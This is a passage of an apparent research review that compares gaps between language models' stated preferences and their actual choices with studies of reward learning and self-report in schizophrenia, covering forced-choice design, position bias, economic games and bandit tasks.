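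The improvement likely occurs because models often have no general view on whether privacy matters more than justice. A model that has to pick one will guess, and the researcher records the guess as a stated preference. When the models could avoid choosing, they did so on 48% to 100% of the abstract questions, depending on the model. They were more likely to stick to the answers they did give.

In the dilemmas, neutral answers had the opposite effect because some models gave almost no other answers. Versions of Mistral's 8B model were neutral in nearly every dilemma, leaving too few choices to rank 16 values. A correlation of zero between a decent ranking and one based on so few choices is very weak evidence of a gap.

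Defenders of the carry-over view could object that the researchers improved the correlation by excluding the hard cases. This is partly unfair, because a model that answers "it depends" has not contradicted itself whichever way it later chooses. But a neutral answer can also be a trained habit of not taking sides. If a model always said "it depends" and then chose privacy in nearly every dilemma, its answers would describe its choices badly, and excluding them would hide a real mismatch.

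The researchers set the models to give their most probable answer each time, and argue that the rankings therefore reflect genuine tendencies rather than random variation. This setting removes one kind of noise, but a model that always chose the option labelled A would also give the same answers on every run. As with the patients, answers that are consistent under one set of conditions may not be consistent under another.

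They also tried to close the gap by putting a model's own stated ranking into its prompt, with instructions to follow it when values conflicted. This rarely helped, and it lowered the correlation for the Claude models. The researchers suggest that a list of values is often too weak to override a model's existing tendencies. The models may also have disagreed with the annotating model about which values an action served, in which case a model could follow its ranking and still score badly.

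### Comparing a principle with a particular case

*Alignment Revisited*, which reported one of the first gaps between models' general principles and their decisions, used forced choice throughout. The researchers wrote 23 general questions and several concrete scenarios for each. They asked every general question in ten wordings to estimate how often the model endorsed a principle, then counted how often it followed that principle in the scenarios. The deviation is the difference between the two proportions:

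$$D = \left|\,P(\text{principle} \mid \text{scenario}) - P(\text{principle})\,\right|$$

If a model endorses a principle in nine of ten wordings but follows it in only half of the scenarios, the deviation is 0.4. The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Much stronger models have since replaced both.

Because the deviation can't be negative, chance variation tends to inflate it. Suppose a model has no leaning either way and answers ten general questions and ten scenarios at random. Its true deviation is zero, but its measured deviation will average about 0.18. This inflation disappears for a model that answers the same way every time, so it probably accounts for only part of the reported figures.

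More seriously, many of the scenarios don't test the principle in the general question. GPT agreed that sacrificing one life to save five was acceptable. It then chose to have a driverless car swerve and hit one pedestrian instead of five, but not two instead of five. The researchers counted the last answer as a deviation from a utilitarian principle. A strict utilitarian would have swerved both times, but GPT had only agreed to trade one life for five, and both of its choices were consistent with that.

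Other general questions match their scenarios even less closely. One is whether people care more about looks than money when choosing a partner. In the scenario, the model plays Peter, who earns $80,000 a year and has to choose between two women. The answer to the general question is a belief about people, not a preference. Another general question is whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, but the scenario makes the model refer to a nurse as either "she" or "he", with no neutral option.

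Lydia Nottingham, who co-wrote *Mind the Gap*, generally defends forced choice but objects to both of these set-ups. Wang and colleagues pointed out that the scenarios were also hypothetical.

The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet show how much the format matters. Claude made choices in the scenarios but gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions, despite instructions to choose, so the researchers had to leave it out. If they had forced it to answer the general questions, they might well have reported a large gap for Claude too, based on views it had declined to state.

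One of their examples is harder to attribute to the measurements, because it does not depend on matching a vague principle to a particular case. GPT, playing Peter, chose the more attractive woman over the one with the higher income. When it played Kate choosing between men, it chose the one with the higher income. Asked for its reasons, it cited compatibility and did not mention that the chooser was a woman. This is a mistake about the cause of a choice, like those that Freedman and Toni found, although a single example can't show how often such mistakes happen.

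### Position bias

Any forced choice lists one option before the other. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines experiments in which models chose between texts, such as product descriptions, written by people or by models. In the 27 sets of results, the order of the texts decided between 8% and 84% of the choices, with a median of 40%.

A strong position bias pulls any preference towards an even split, which can make a single result very misleading. Llama 3.1 70B seemed to favour its own product descriptions about 20 percentage points less than those by other models. But it had decided 72% of the choices involving its own descriptions by position, compared with 26% of the rest. Among the choices that stayed the same in both orders, the difference almost vanished. Across four sets of results, however, removing the choices decided by position barely changed the average.

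*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that order bias had the most effect when two options were close in value. A badly designed test can therefore still detect a strong preference, but the result for a weak preference may depend entirely on which option came first.

Researchers usually deal with this by showing each option first half of the time. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, show that this precaution can conceal the bias. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas, 20 times in each order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times. Since each option was B in half of the trials, the model appeared to favour them equally, and it got the same score as a model that had considered the dilemma and found it perfectly balanced.

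Won and colleagues measured how decided a model was by averaging $2\,|P - 0.5|$ over the dilemmas, where $P$ is the proportion of times it chose one option. This is 1 for a model that always makes the same choice and 0 for one that splits evenly. On all 18 dilemmas, DeepSeek-V4-Flash mostly gave the same letter whichever order the options were in. This split its choices almost evenly between the options, so its score of 0.06 doesn't necessarily mean it had almost no preferences. When it could reason before answering, it mostly repeated the letter on only four dilemmas, and its score rose to 0.63.

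Opus changed in a similar way, but most of the rise in its score came from how the researchers sent the questions. The score went from 0.34 to 0.66 when they stopped using Anthropic's command-line program and sent the questions directly to the model, with reasoning switched off both times. A study that collected stated preferences through one program and choices through another could therefore find a gap where the model had none. Won and colleagues argue that the low scores could not be interpreted, but they don't regard the higher ones as the models' true values.

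Their warning applies to some reassuring results. *CCD-Bench* (2025) gave 17 models 2,182 dilemmas with ten options each, in a balanced order, and reported negligible position bias. But it pooled the models, so a bias toward early options in some could have cancelled a bias toward late options in others. The results still showed some bias. When models chose the option representing Confucian Asia, it had been listed first 15.6% of the time, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

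A better approach is to estimate the bias separately for each model. Wang and colleagues did this by adding a term for it to the formula for the model's choices:

$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B + \alpha)}}$$

Here $u_A$ and $u_B$ measure how much the model favours each task, and $\alpha$ measures how much it favours whichever task comes first. They called the bias strong if a model would choose one position at least 76% of the time when the options were equally attractive. Six of their 20 models reached this threshold when choosing between questions, and seven did when choosing between samples of professional work. The correction works well if the bias is constant, but it may not fully remove the bias from a model like Llama 3.1 70B, which relied on position much more for some texts than for others.

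The position of a neutral option can also affect whether a model chooses it. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) found that moving an "unknown" option around a list switched the model between answering and abstaining on 7.8% of questions, but changed the overall rate of abstention by less than three percentage points. In *Mind the Gap*, the neutral options always came last, which may have affected how often models chose them. But an effect of the size found in the Korean model would not explain why some models were neutral half of the time and others always were.

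### Separating preferences from imprecise decisions

A model's choices might also differ from its preferences because it plans badly or makes random errors. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tried to separate such failures from preferences in three mid-sized models: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B.

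Each model answered 15 sets of simple questions adapted mostly from economics, such as how to divide tokens between itself and someone else. It also played three games with a scripted partner whose strategy the prompt explained. In one, players could pay into a common fund. In another, they had to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss, and in the last they drew on a resource that could run out. The choices in all of these also had stated effects on the environment.

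The researchers assumed that a model judges an outcome by

$$U = \theta_m\left[(1-\theta_a)X + \theta_a Y\right] - \theta_{eq}\,|X-Y| + \theta_{env}E$$

where $X$ is the model's own earnings, $Y$ is its partner's and $E$ is the effect on the environment. The weight $\theta_m$ is for money, $\theta_{eq}$ for avoiding inequality and $\theta_{env}$ for the environment. Altruism, $\theta_a$, is the share of the money weight that goes to the partner's earnings.

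Suppose a token paid into the common fund returns 0.4 to the player who paid it and gives 0.8 to the partner. Leaving aside inequality and the environment, a completely selfish player loses 0.6 on each token. A player with an altruism of 0.5 gains 0.1 on each token (0.5 × (−0.6) + 0.5 × 0.8) and should pay in as much as possible.

Real choices are less tidy. In the last round of a game, when there is nothing left to plan for, the method gives each possible action $a$, from 0 to 10 tokens, the probability

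$$P(a) = (1-\epsilon)\,\frac{e^{\beta U_a}}{\sum_{k} e^{\beta U_k}} + \frac{\epsilon}{11}$$

The precision, $\beta$, is high for a model that nearly always takes the best action, and $\epsilon$ is the chance that it picks one at random. In earlier rounds, the method also allows for short-sighted planning and a habit of repeating the last action. It estimates all of these along with the preferences. Repeating a scenario helps separate random slips from preferences, since slips vary between attempts, while a preference should push choices in the same direction.

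The gap remained. When answering the simple questions, all three models gave about equal weight to their own earnings and the other person's, but their altruism was close to zero in all three games. They also gave the environment much less weight in the games. Poor planning can't account for this, because the gap was still there in the final round. In every game, the models earned more for themselves than their answers to the simple questions predicted.

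Part of the gap may still come from the simple questions, which seem to exaggerate concern for the environment. Abels and colleagues also told the models what to value, so they could compare each estimate with a known target. When the instructions gave the environment no weight, the questions still produced an average weight of 0.21, compared with 0.03 in the games. When the instructions were to value only money, the questions produced a money weight of 0.63, compared with 0.98 in the games.

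The questions don't seem to exaggerate altruism. They gave 0.01 when the instructions specified an altruism of 0, and 0.96 when the instructions specified 1. So the difference in altruism between questions and games is the more convincing part of the gap.

The gap might still depend on how the models understood the task. A model that treats a game as something to win may maximise its own score without being selfish elsewhere, just as a generous person may play Monopoly ruthlessly. Abels and colleagues used only one description of each game, and acknowledge that their method can't guarantee a unique way to separate preferences from errors. The tokens were imaginary in both settings, so the models' choices were not revealed preferences in the strict sense.

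### Gaps that survive

Random noise weakens correlations and scatters choices, but it doesn't turn a positive correlation into a strong negative one or push choices steadily in one direction. It therefore doesn't explain the difference in altruism or the reversal in Kocielnik and colleagues' stereotyping task, where stronger promises to avoid bias went with more biased answers.

Zhou and Ackerman found that models work no harder for outcomes they prefer. This finding is also fairly unlikely to be a measurement artifact, because the same test easily detected the effect of telling a model to try harder. However, it is about effort rather than choices.

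The medical decisions fall somewhere in between. Yamin and colleagues allowed for imprecise choices, and two of their four models still showed a large gap. But it is hard to know how much of that gap comes from the models until someone repeats the experiment with the same description of deferring in both prompts.

Freedman and Toni's results on stated reasons show both effects. Many of the mismatches were near-ties, as the measurement view would predict. But random variation in a model's choices can't easily explain why deleting the attribute the model had named mattered less than deleting the fitted one, because that variation would have affected both deletions.

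## Whether the patients' deficit is a failure of self-report

The carry-over view works only if the patients' deficit is something like a failure of self-report. The explicit task can't show this, because it scores only choices. A patient could have scored well without being able to explain any of their choices, or could have described all eight pictures correctly and still scored badly because they lost concentration.

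A language model with the same deficit would choose badly after feedback, which is different from choosing consistently but misdescribing those choices. The psychiatric finding could still be relevant if patients chose badly because they had no clear idea of what the pictures were worth. Whether that explains their choices depends on what the task requires of them.

### What the explicit task demands

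Participants learn four pairs of pictures at once, so several trials can pass before a pair reappears, and they have to remember which picture they chose and the outcome. Gradual learning from reward would eventually teach them which picture to choose, but working memory is much quicker.

Collins, Brown and colleagues (2014), in *Working Memory Contributions to Reinforcement Learning Impairments in Schizophrenia*, tried to find out which of the two caused the deficit. According to Brown University (2014), the researchers showed images to 49 people with schizophrenia and 36 without it, who learned by trial and error which of three buttons went with each image. Someone with a perfect memory would need to see each image at most three times. Each round had two to six images. Adding images put more strain on memory, but the feedback for each image stayed the same.

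Both groups took longer to learn the larger sets, and patients did worse overall. Either poor memory or slow learning could have caused this, so the researchers fitted a model in which both contribute to every choice. Ging-Jehli, Rac-Lubashevsky and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Electroencephalography Phenotyping Uncovers Distinct Neurocomputational Mechanisms Underlying Learning Impairments Across Psychopathologies*, use a version in which, leaving aside random presses, the chance of pressing the correct button is

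$$P = w\,P_{\text{memory}} + (1-w)\,P_{\text{slow}}, \qquad w = \rho\,\min\left(1,\ \frac{C}{n}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of images in the round, $C$ is how many the person can hold in mind, and $\rho$ is how much they rely on memory in general.

Suppose $\rho$ is 0.9, memory gives the right button 95% of the time, and slow learning has so far reached 50%. With two images, someone who can hold three in memory and someone who can hold only two both get about 90% right. With three images, the first person still gets about 90%, but the second gets 77%. With six, they get 70% and 64%. The smaller capacity lowers accuracy most when the set is just too large for it, because with large sets both people depend mainly on slow learning.

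Collins and colleagues found that differences in working memory, not slow learning, accounted for the patients' poor performance. But their task may have been much better at detecting differences in working memory than in slow learning, as they acknowledged in a follow-up, *Interactions Among Working Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Effort in Value-Based Choice* (Collins, Albrecht and colleagues, 2017). In the new version of the task, a correct press earned one or two points, and some images were more likely to earn two. Participants then took a surprise test in which they saw pairs of the images and picked the one they thought had been more rewarding.

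The 49 patients made more errors than the 32 controls during learning. Controls did about as well with three images as with two, but patients were already clearly worse with three. On the surprise test, patients did as well as controls, whether the difference in points was large or small.

Habit alone could not produce this result. Every image had one correct button, and participants learned it equally well whether it usually earned one point or two, so merely strengthening repeated presses would not have enabled them to tell the images apart. The patients must have learned something about value, and they could use it to judge which image was more rewarding. That judgment is closer to a statement of value than anything in the training phase of the consortium's task. However, participants answered a similar question in the consortium's transfer phase, and there patients were worse than controls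 at telling frequent winners from occasional ones.

Barch and colleagues also gave participants a short working memory test, which involved putting mixed letters and numbers in order. Once they adjusted for these scores, only the schizoaffective group still did significantly worse than controls on the explicit task. The adjustment is rough because one short test measures working memory imperfectly, and a difference may remain even if it is no longer significant. Still, the result fits with the button experiments in suggesting that a good part of the deficit in schizophrenia comes from trouble holding information in mind.

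Ging-Jehli's study came from the same consortium and added EEG recordings. The 255 participants included people with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and major depression, and all three groups had trouble learning. The main problems in schizophrenia were difficulty using working memory, even with few images, and learning less from errors. The bipolar group showed weaker signs of both working memory and gradual learning. People with depression used working memory when the sets of images grew, but seemed to manage it less efficiently. If Ging-Jehli and colleagues are right, similar scores on a learning task can have different causes, even among patients.

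Rather than emphasizing memory, Hernaus, Gold and colleagues suggest in *Impaired Expected Value Computations Coupled With Overreliance on Stimulus-Response Learning in Schizophrenia* that patients have trouble representing how much reward to expect, and so depend too heavily on learned responses. This is somewhat closer to what the carry-over view requires, since a person with no clear representation of an option's value would have little to report, but it is still a claim about how people make choices.

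There is also some evidence that patients can use verbal information about value normally. In *Confirmation Bias in the Course of Instructed Reinforcement Learning in Schizophrenia-Spectrum Disorders*, Frydecka, Piotrowski and colleagues (2022) had 102 patients and 120 controls learn which Japanese characters were most often correct. Beforehand, the researchers told everyone that one character was the best, although it was correct only 30% of the time. Patients learned less well than controls (57% against 61% correct), but the false statement misled both groups about equally. Controls then recovered from it faster.

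An earlier study of 48 patients found that they were less misled than controls, so the matter isn't settled. In the larger sample, patients could understand a sentence and let it guide their choices for many trials, but they were worse at correcting it from experience. Frydecka and colleagues suspect a problem in the basal ganglia, which are thought to support implicit learning, but had no brain scans to test this. Such a problem would be the opposite of the usual finding.

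### Whether the implicit task is implicit

The comparison with models also assumes that patients learn the face task without knowing it. Researchers tend to describe participants as unaware that one answer pays more often, as *Stressful Life Events and Reward Processing in Adults* does. But participants could notice this without being told, and no published study seems to have tried the competing memory task that Barch and colleagues proposed.

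Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, reviewed several areas of decision research and found little convincing evidence that unconscious influences matter much. In their view, many studies had concluded that people were unaware of something only because the researchers had asked them badly. They give four criteria for a good test of awareness.

The first is *reliability*, which means that anything that doesn't affect the choices shouldn't affect the answers either. For example, a participant who thinks that spotting the pattern is cheating might deny having seen it, even if that belief doesn't affect their choices.

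*Relevance* means asking about the information that drove the choice. In a 1970s experiment, shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the one on the far right. They said they had chosen it for its quality and denied that its position had mattered. Newell and Shanks think the shoppers may have been right. If they went from left to right and switched whenever the next pair seemed no worse than the last, they would end up on the right while judging only quality. In that case, asking them about position was asking about something that had not itself driven their choice.

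The other two criteria are *immediacy* and *sensitivity*. Immediacy means asking people during the task or straight after it, before they forget. Sensitivity means giving them every chance to show what they know, for instance by showing them the same cues again. *The relation between implicit statistical learning and proactivity as revealed by EEG* shows how much sensitivity can matter. Its 48 participants had to spot a target that tended to follow a certain cue, and 26 said afterwards that the order had been random. When these 26 had to pick which of four stimuli had come before the target most often, 13 were right, compared with the six or seven expected by chance.

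The patients in the early face experiment, none of whom had noticed the unequal rewards, may have been in a similar position. Someone who has decided that "long" is lucky today, and presses it whenever in doubt, is acting on a conscious belief, yet could truthfully say they never noticed that one mouth was rewarded more often than the other. A better test would be to ask patients after each block which key they press when unsure and which one they would bet on.

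Katthagen, Mathys and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling subjective relevance in schizophrenia and its relation to aberrant salience*, made conscious learning less likely by giving people no reason to attempt it. Their 42 patients and 42 controls pressed one button for a picture of a coin and another for a blue circle. The researchers told them to ignore a coloured or grey shape that appeared before each picture. At any given point, either the colour or the shape predicted the picture with 80% accuracy. Participants received all the money they saw, whichever button they pressed. They responded more slowly when the cue predicted the wrong picture, so they had learned the connection, though some may have been aware of it.

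If learning on the face task turns out to be partly conscious, the patients' normal scores would show that they can form a simple belief about reward and act on it. That would weaken the carry-over view, because this ability is part of what they are supposed to be bad at.

### When patients rate what they have learned

A few studies have measured patients' learning both by their behaviour and by what they say. Most use the Salience Attribution Test, in which participants win money by pressing a key quickly when a black square appears. Before the square, they see a red or blue picture of an animal or a household object. For one participant, there might be a chance to win money after 87.5% of blue pictures and 12.5% of red ones, regardless of what the pictures show. For another, the chance might come more often after animals than after objects.

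The researchers don't tell participants which kinds of picture are more likely to bring a reward. After each block of 64 trials, participants rate that likelihood for each kind of picture from 0 to 100%, as *Altered Insular Function during Aberrant Salience Processing* describes. The test therefore measures the same learning in two ways. People who have learned which pictures tend to bring a reward should respond faster after seeing them and rate them higher.

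In *Are persistent delusions in schizophrenia associated with aberrant salience?* (2016), Abboud, Roiser and colleagues gave the test to 18 patients whose delusions had persisted despite treatment and to 31 controls.

| | Controls | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster they responded after pictures that usually paid | 8.9 ms | 12.3 ms |
| Rating of pictures that usually paid, second block | 60% | 35% |
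| Rating of pictures that seldom paid, second block | 21% | 28% |
| Gap between the two ratings, both blocks | 33 points | 8 points |

The true gap was 75 points, and even the controls' ratings fell well short of it. The patients' ratings barely separated the two kinds of picture, although the patients sped up for the better ones at least as much as controls did. Of all the psychiatric results, this comes closest to what the carry-over view describes, because what the patients had learned showed in their behaviour but mostly not in their answers.

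The reaction times are weak evidence. Twelve milliseconds is a small difference for people who took about 350 to respond, and the patients varied so much that their true average difference could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 25. The effect is small in healthy people too. In *Adaptive and aberrant reward prediction signals in the human brain*, healthy volunteers' ratings differed by 31 points on average, but their reaction times differed by only 6.5 milliseconds, even after the researchers excluded an outlier. As with the consortium's two tasks, the noisier measure could miss a real deficit.

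The poor ratings are better established. *Membrane lipidomics in schizophrenia patients* mentions an earlier study in which people in their first episode of psychosis had the same difficulty. Neumann and Linscott (2018), in *S70. ABERRANT SALIENCE*, found that the ratings of 30 people with schizophrenia separated the pictures less well than those of 33 people with anxiety or 30 with no disorder. So the difficulty doesn't seem to be a general effect of psychiatric illness.

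*Neural Correlates of Aberrant Salience and Source Monitoring in Schizophrenia*, a review of brain-imaging research, reports more mixed results. Only two of five studies that used the test found significant differences between clinical groups and controls in this kind of learning. In one, which fits the pattern fairly well, patients had a very large deficit in ratings and a moderate but statistically non-significant one in reaction times. In the other, people at high risk of psychosis did worse on both measures, so there was no dissociation.

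Even a clean result would need careful interpretation, because participants rate how often blue animals pay, which is a fact about the experiment. They don't report which pictures they like or why they pressed the key quickly. The equivalent for a language model would be to ask which kinds of answer its developers rewarded in training. A model could be quite wrong about that and still say correctly that it would rather write crossword clues than convert temperatures.

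It is also hard to report what one knows as a percentage. In Abboud and colleagues' patients, the gap between the two ratings correlated with IQ at 0.66. The patients in the surprise test with the images only had to say which of two was more rewarding, and they did as well as the other participants. Perhaps many patients know which option is better but have trouble saying by how much. However, Abboud's patients were unusually ill, so the difference in samples could also matter. Testing this explanation would require asking the same people both kinds of question.

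### Reports of pleasure

Enjoyment is closer to preference than a reward rate is, and psychiatrists regularly ask patients about it. In *A New Perspective on Anhedonia in Schizophrenia* (2012), Gregory Strauss and James Gold pointed out that patients report about as much pleasure as other people while something pleasant is happening, but less when asked how much they would enjoy something in the future.

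Strauss and Gold attribute this to the different sources people draw on for their answers. A person eating a good meal can report the feeling as it happens, but to say how much they would enjoy a dinner next week, they have to rely on memory and on general beliefs about themselves, such as "I don't enjoy going out". Healthy people's beliefs of this kind tend to be too positive, while patients' are not. Memory may add to the problem, since according to *Psychological Dimensions Relevant to Motivation and Pleasure in Schizophrenia*, patients with more severe negative symptoms lose information about rewards more quickly.

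This is a better human precedent for the carry-over view than the explicit task is, because it concerns what people say about themselves and explains why they might get it wrong. But it compares two self-reports rather than a self-report and a choice.

This account predicts that a language model's answers during a task should match its choices better than its answers before the task. The earlier answers should follow some general description of itself that the model could have picked up in training. A researcher could ask a model to rate a tedious sorting job before it starts and again after 50 lines, then offer it a different job and see which rating better predicts whether it switches.

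The researcher would have to keep the rating out of the conversation in which the model chooses. Otherwise the model might act in line with what it had just said, as many of the 11 models tested by Kocielnik and colleagues, including Qwen 235B, seemed to do. Keeping the two apart is easier with models than with people, because the researcher can copy the conversation at line 50, ask for the rating in one copy and offer the new job in the other.

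The theory doesn't predict whether a model asked in advance would overstate or understate its enthusiasm. Patients expect less pleasure than healthy people do because of what they believe about themselves, but a model's training text might bias its answers in either direction.

### What people say they would pay

Economists call people's tendency to overstate what they would pay *hypothetical bias*. In 2001 John List and Craig Gallet combined the results of 29 experiments and found that people overstated their valuations by a factor of about three on average. A 2005 meta-analysis of 28 studies by James Murphy and colleagues suggests that the typical bias is smaller. The median ratio of stated to actual value was 1.35, and a few very large ratios pulled up the average. At the median ratio, someone who says they would give $27 to protect a lake would actually give $20.

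This is a stated–revealed gap in the strict sense. People mostly overstate what they would pay, partly because a generous survey answer costs them nothing and makes a good impression.

If language models behave similarly, they should claim they would sacrifice more for a worthy result than they do when the sacrifice is real. The gap in altruism that Abels and colleagues found in Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B can't test this, because none of the tokens were real.

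The most practical real burden to place on a model is work. A researcher could ask a model how many temperatures it would convert in return for a small donation to a children's hospital. The researcher could then make the same offer in a fresh conversation, letting the model stop whenever it likes and actually paying the hospital. If the model shows hypothetical bias, it should stop before it reaches the number it gave. The gap should shrink if the first question makes clear that the model will have to do whatever it promises.

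Both predictions assume that the model minds the work. Wang and colleagues found an aversion to tedium in many of their 20 models, which gives some reason to think that capable models do mind it, at least in the sense that they avoid tedious work when they can. A model without this aversion would have no reason to promise more than it delivers, so any gap between its answers and its choices would need another explanation.

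## What language models get wrong when they learn from reward

The patients were still learning when researchers tested them, but most of the language models described so far had finished training. Results from finished models can't show how choices and self-reports develop while a model learns from reward. If models share the patients' pattern, reward should improve their choices without improving what they can say about those choices. Researchers can test this by putting feedback in a model's prompt or by using reward to update its weights.

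### Choosing between buttons

The usual test of learning from feedback in the prompt is a *bandit task*, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". The player chooses among several buttons, each of which gives random rewards around its own fixed average. The player doesn't know the averages and has a limited number of presses. The button that has given the best rewards so far is the safe choice, but another might be better.

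The *upper-confidence-bound rule*, or UCB, is a standard way to handle this trade-off. It gives each button a score:

$$\text{score}_i = \bar{r}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}}$$

Here $\bar{r}_i$ is the average payment from button $i$ so far, $n_i$ is how often the player has pressed it, and $t$ is the total number of presses. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the player learns more about the button. The player always presses the button with the highest score. After 20 presses of three buttons, the scores might look like this:

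| Button | Presses | Average payment | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 12 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 1.31 |
| Blue | 6 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Green | 2 | 0.30 | 1.73 | 2.03 |

The rule selects green, although green has the lowest average, because two presses give little information about it. If green gives a reward of 0.2 on each of the next two presses, its score falls to 1.49 while blue's rises to 1.52, so the player switches to blue. An unpressed button has an infinite score, so the player presses every button once before repeating any.

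Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave this task to Gemma 2 27B, a mid-sized Google model that much stronger ones have since replaced. The prompt listed the earlier presses and payments and told the model to write down the UCB rule, calculate the scores and act on them. Over 64 games of 50 presses, the calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. But even after a correct calculation, the model usually pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried, which the researchers call a greedy choice. The share of greedy choices is 64% in the paper's introduction but 58% in its detailed results, where only 21% of choices were the button that the rule required.

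Gemma could work out in words what to do but then did something else, a mismatch researchers call the *knowing-doing gap*. This is roughly the reverse of the pattern in patients, who shifted towards the rewarded answer on the face task, apparently without noticing the difference in reward.

The gap covers less than its name suggests. Under the study's definition, a choice counts as greedy only if the rule required a different button. Once a model has tried every button, the best button it has tried is the best button overall, so all the greedy choices must have come while some buttons were still untried. At that stage, "knowing" meant little more than writing down that an untried button has an infinite score. A model that never tries half the buttons can also make a greedy choice on almost every press, so this one habit may account for much of the total.

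In the response that Schmied and colleagues publish as an example, Gemma gave the untried buttons infinite scores, then wrote that green had the highest score and pressed it. Its choice matched its stated conclusion, but both contradicted its own calculation two lines earlier, so the example doesn't clearly show a mismatch between the model's words and its actions.

When the researchers made Gemma try every button first, it did almost as well as the UCB rule. So Gemma could use feedback to choose the better option, which patients find hard in the explicit task. It had trouble exploring and stuck with one choice for too long, whereas MacDonald and colleagues' patients too often abandoned a choice that had just been rewarded.

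Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model in the study, tended to press a button again if it appeared many times in the prompt, even when that button had earned low rewards. It did so in up to 96% of cases, compared with 14% for the 27B model. This fits Kwon and colleagues' finding that models mostly imitate the earlier attempts in their prompt, and it resembles the habit process in Collins's account of human learning.

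### What reinforcement learning changed

Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2B and 9B models on the rewards from many such games. Both models received higher rewards afterwards. With ten buttons, the 2B model tried fewer of them early in training, but by the end it tried about 12 percentage points more than before training. When a button had appeared up to ten times in a row, the share of its choices that copied the most frequent button fell from 70% to 35%.

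Rewarding the model directly for exploring worked better. An extra point for each new button during training raised the share of buttons it tried from about 50% to 70%. Without this bonus, training had taught it to explore only a little, probably because a model that rarely tries new buttons rarely learns that trying them increases its reward.

The paper concludes that reinforcement learning narrows the knowing-doing gap, but it measured the gap only in the 27B model, which it did not train with reinforcement learning. *PaperGuide* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained two smaller models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, specifically to narrow the gap when searching scientific papers to answer questions. Such a model may work out that the answer is in a different section and still repeat the same search. The researchers trained the models to draft a plan and then follow it, with separate rewards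 for the plan and the answer. A score that combines accuracy with the number of steps rose by an average of 5.5% for the 3B model and 3.2% for the 7B model, with no loss of accuracy. A narrower gap could explain this improvement, but so could better plans that saved steps.

*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) suggests another reason a model might know the right policy but fail to follow it. Some policies require random choices, and models are bad at making them. For example, when a model writes multiple-choice questions, it puts the right answer at C far too often. This could explain failures in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where a predictable player loses, but not the gap in Gemma, because the UCB rule never requires a random choice.

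### Stronger models and harder decisions

In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 on a longer task, in which each model managed stock for an electronics importer over 26 simulated weeks. The model had to infer hidden problems, such as a congested port or a failing supplier, from noisy weekly reports. With each order, it also had to write down what it thought was happening.

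The researchers scored each model by comparing its costs with those of two computer programs. One did not use the warning signs and always ordered up to a fixed stock level. The other calculated the probability of each hidden problem from the same reports given to the model, then chose the cheapest response. A model scored 0 if its costs matched the first program's and 1 if they matched the second's.

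All four models identified 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week, but their scores ranged from −0.23 to 0.62. Two of them scored lower than the program that ignored the warning signs, even though they named the problems slightly sooner than the other two models.

This may not show a large knowing-doing gap in much stronger models, because naming a problem is only part of knowing what to do about it. Flying in an extra unit costs $15 and a missed sale costs $20, so, ignoring the later value of an unsold unit, air freight is worth it only if the chance of losing the sale is above 75%. A manager could correctly report that the port was congested without knowing whether that chance was 40% or 90%. The better program also had the exact probabilities behind the simulation, while the models had only a description in words.

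The pattern of errors supports this reading. The two weakest models ran out of stock least often in weeks when they had correctly identified a problem, and their records suggest that they spent too much on avoiding shortages. They were acting on their beliefs, but their responses were disproportionate.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that in games with hidden information, models often had accurate internal information about the game when they chose, but it only weakly affected their choices. Their choices were also biased towards particular letters. In GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between internal information and choices mostly closed in games with two actions and reopened in games with three. Some of the gap may therefore come from the same kind of answer-format bias that distorts forced choices between preferences.

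### Artificial languages

A bandit task, like the explicit task, makes it clear that there is something to learn. Psychologists study implicit learning with invented languages instead. People see or hear example sentences, pick up some of the patterns, and often can't say what they are. In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) adapted three such experiments for OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, and asked the models afterwards what they had noticed.

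In the first, the models read short passages with nine invented nouns. Some nouns formed the plural with "-ka", and each of the others had its own ending. The models then had to give plurals for new nouns.

| | Used "-ka", five regular nouns | Used "-ka", three regular nouns | Runs that later named "-ka" as the regular ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human adults | 65% | 52% | Not reported |
| o3-mini | 76% | 57% | 17 of 30 |
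| GPT-4o | 42% | 5% | 0 of 30 |

Using the ending and being able to name it went together rather than dissociating. The model that used the ending more was also the one that could name it. Across its runs with three regular nouns, o3-mini tended to have used "-ka" more in those where it named the ending (a correlation of 0.66).

In the third experiment, the models judged whether strings of letters followed a hidden set of rules and were told after each answer whether they were right. This feedback makes it the closest of the experiments to learning from reward. Both models improved over 120 strings and did better with the simpler rules. Like people, they also answered questions about the simpler rules more accurately, so their answers again reflected the knowledge seen in their choices.

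In the second experiment, the models saw 24 sentences in which certain short words had to go with certain longer ones, then judged new sentences. o3-mini rejected nearly all of them, and in many runs it accurately explained that it had accepted only exact matches to the examples. GPT-4o accepted about 60% of the correct sentences and none of the incorrect ones, even when the only fault was a wrong pairing. But it could not say which words went together or correct the faulty pairings.

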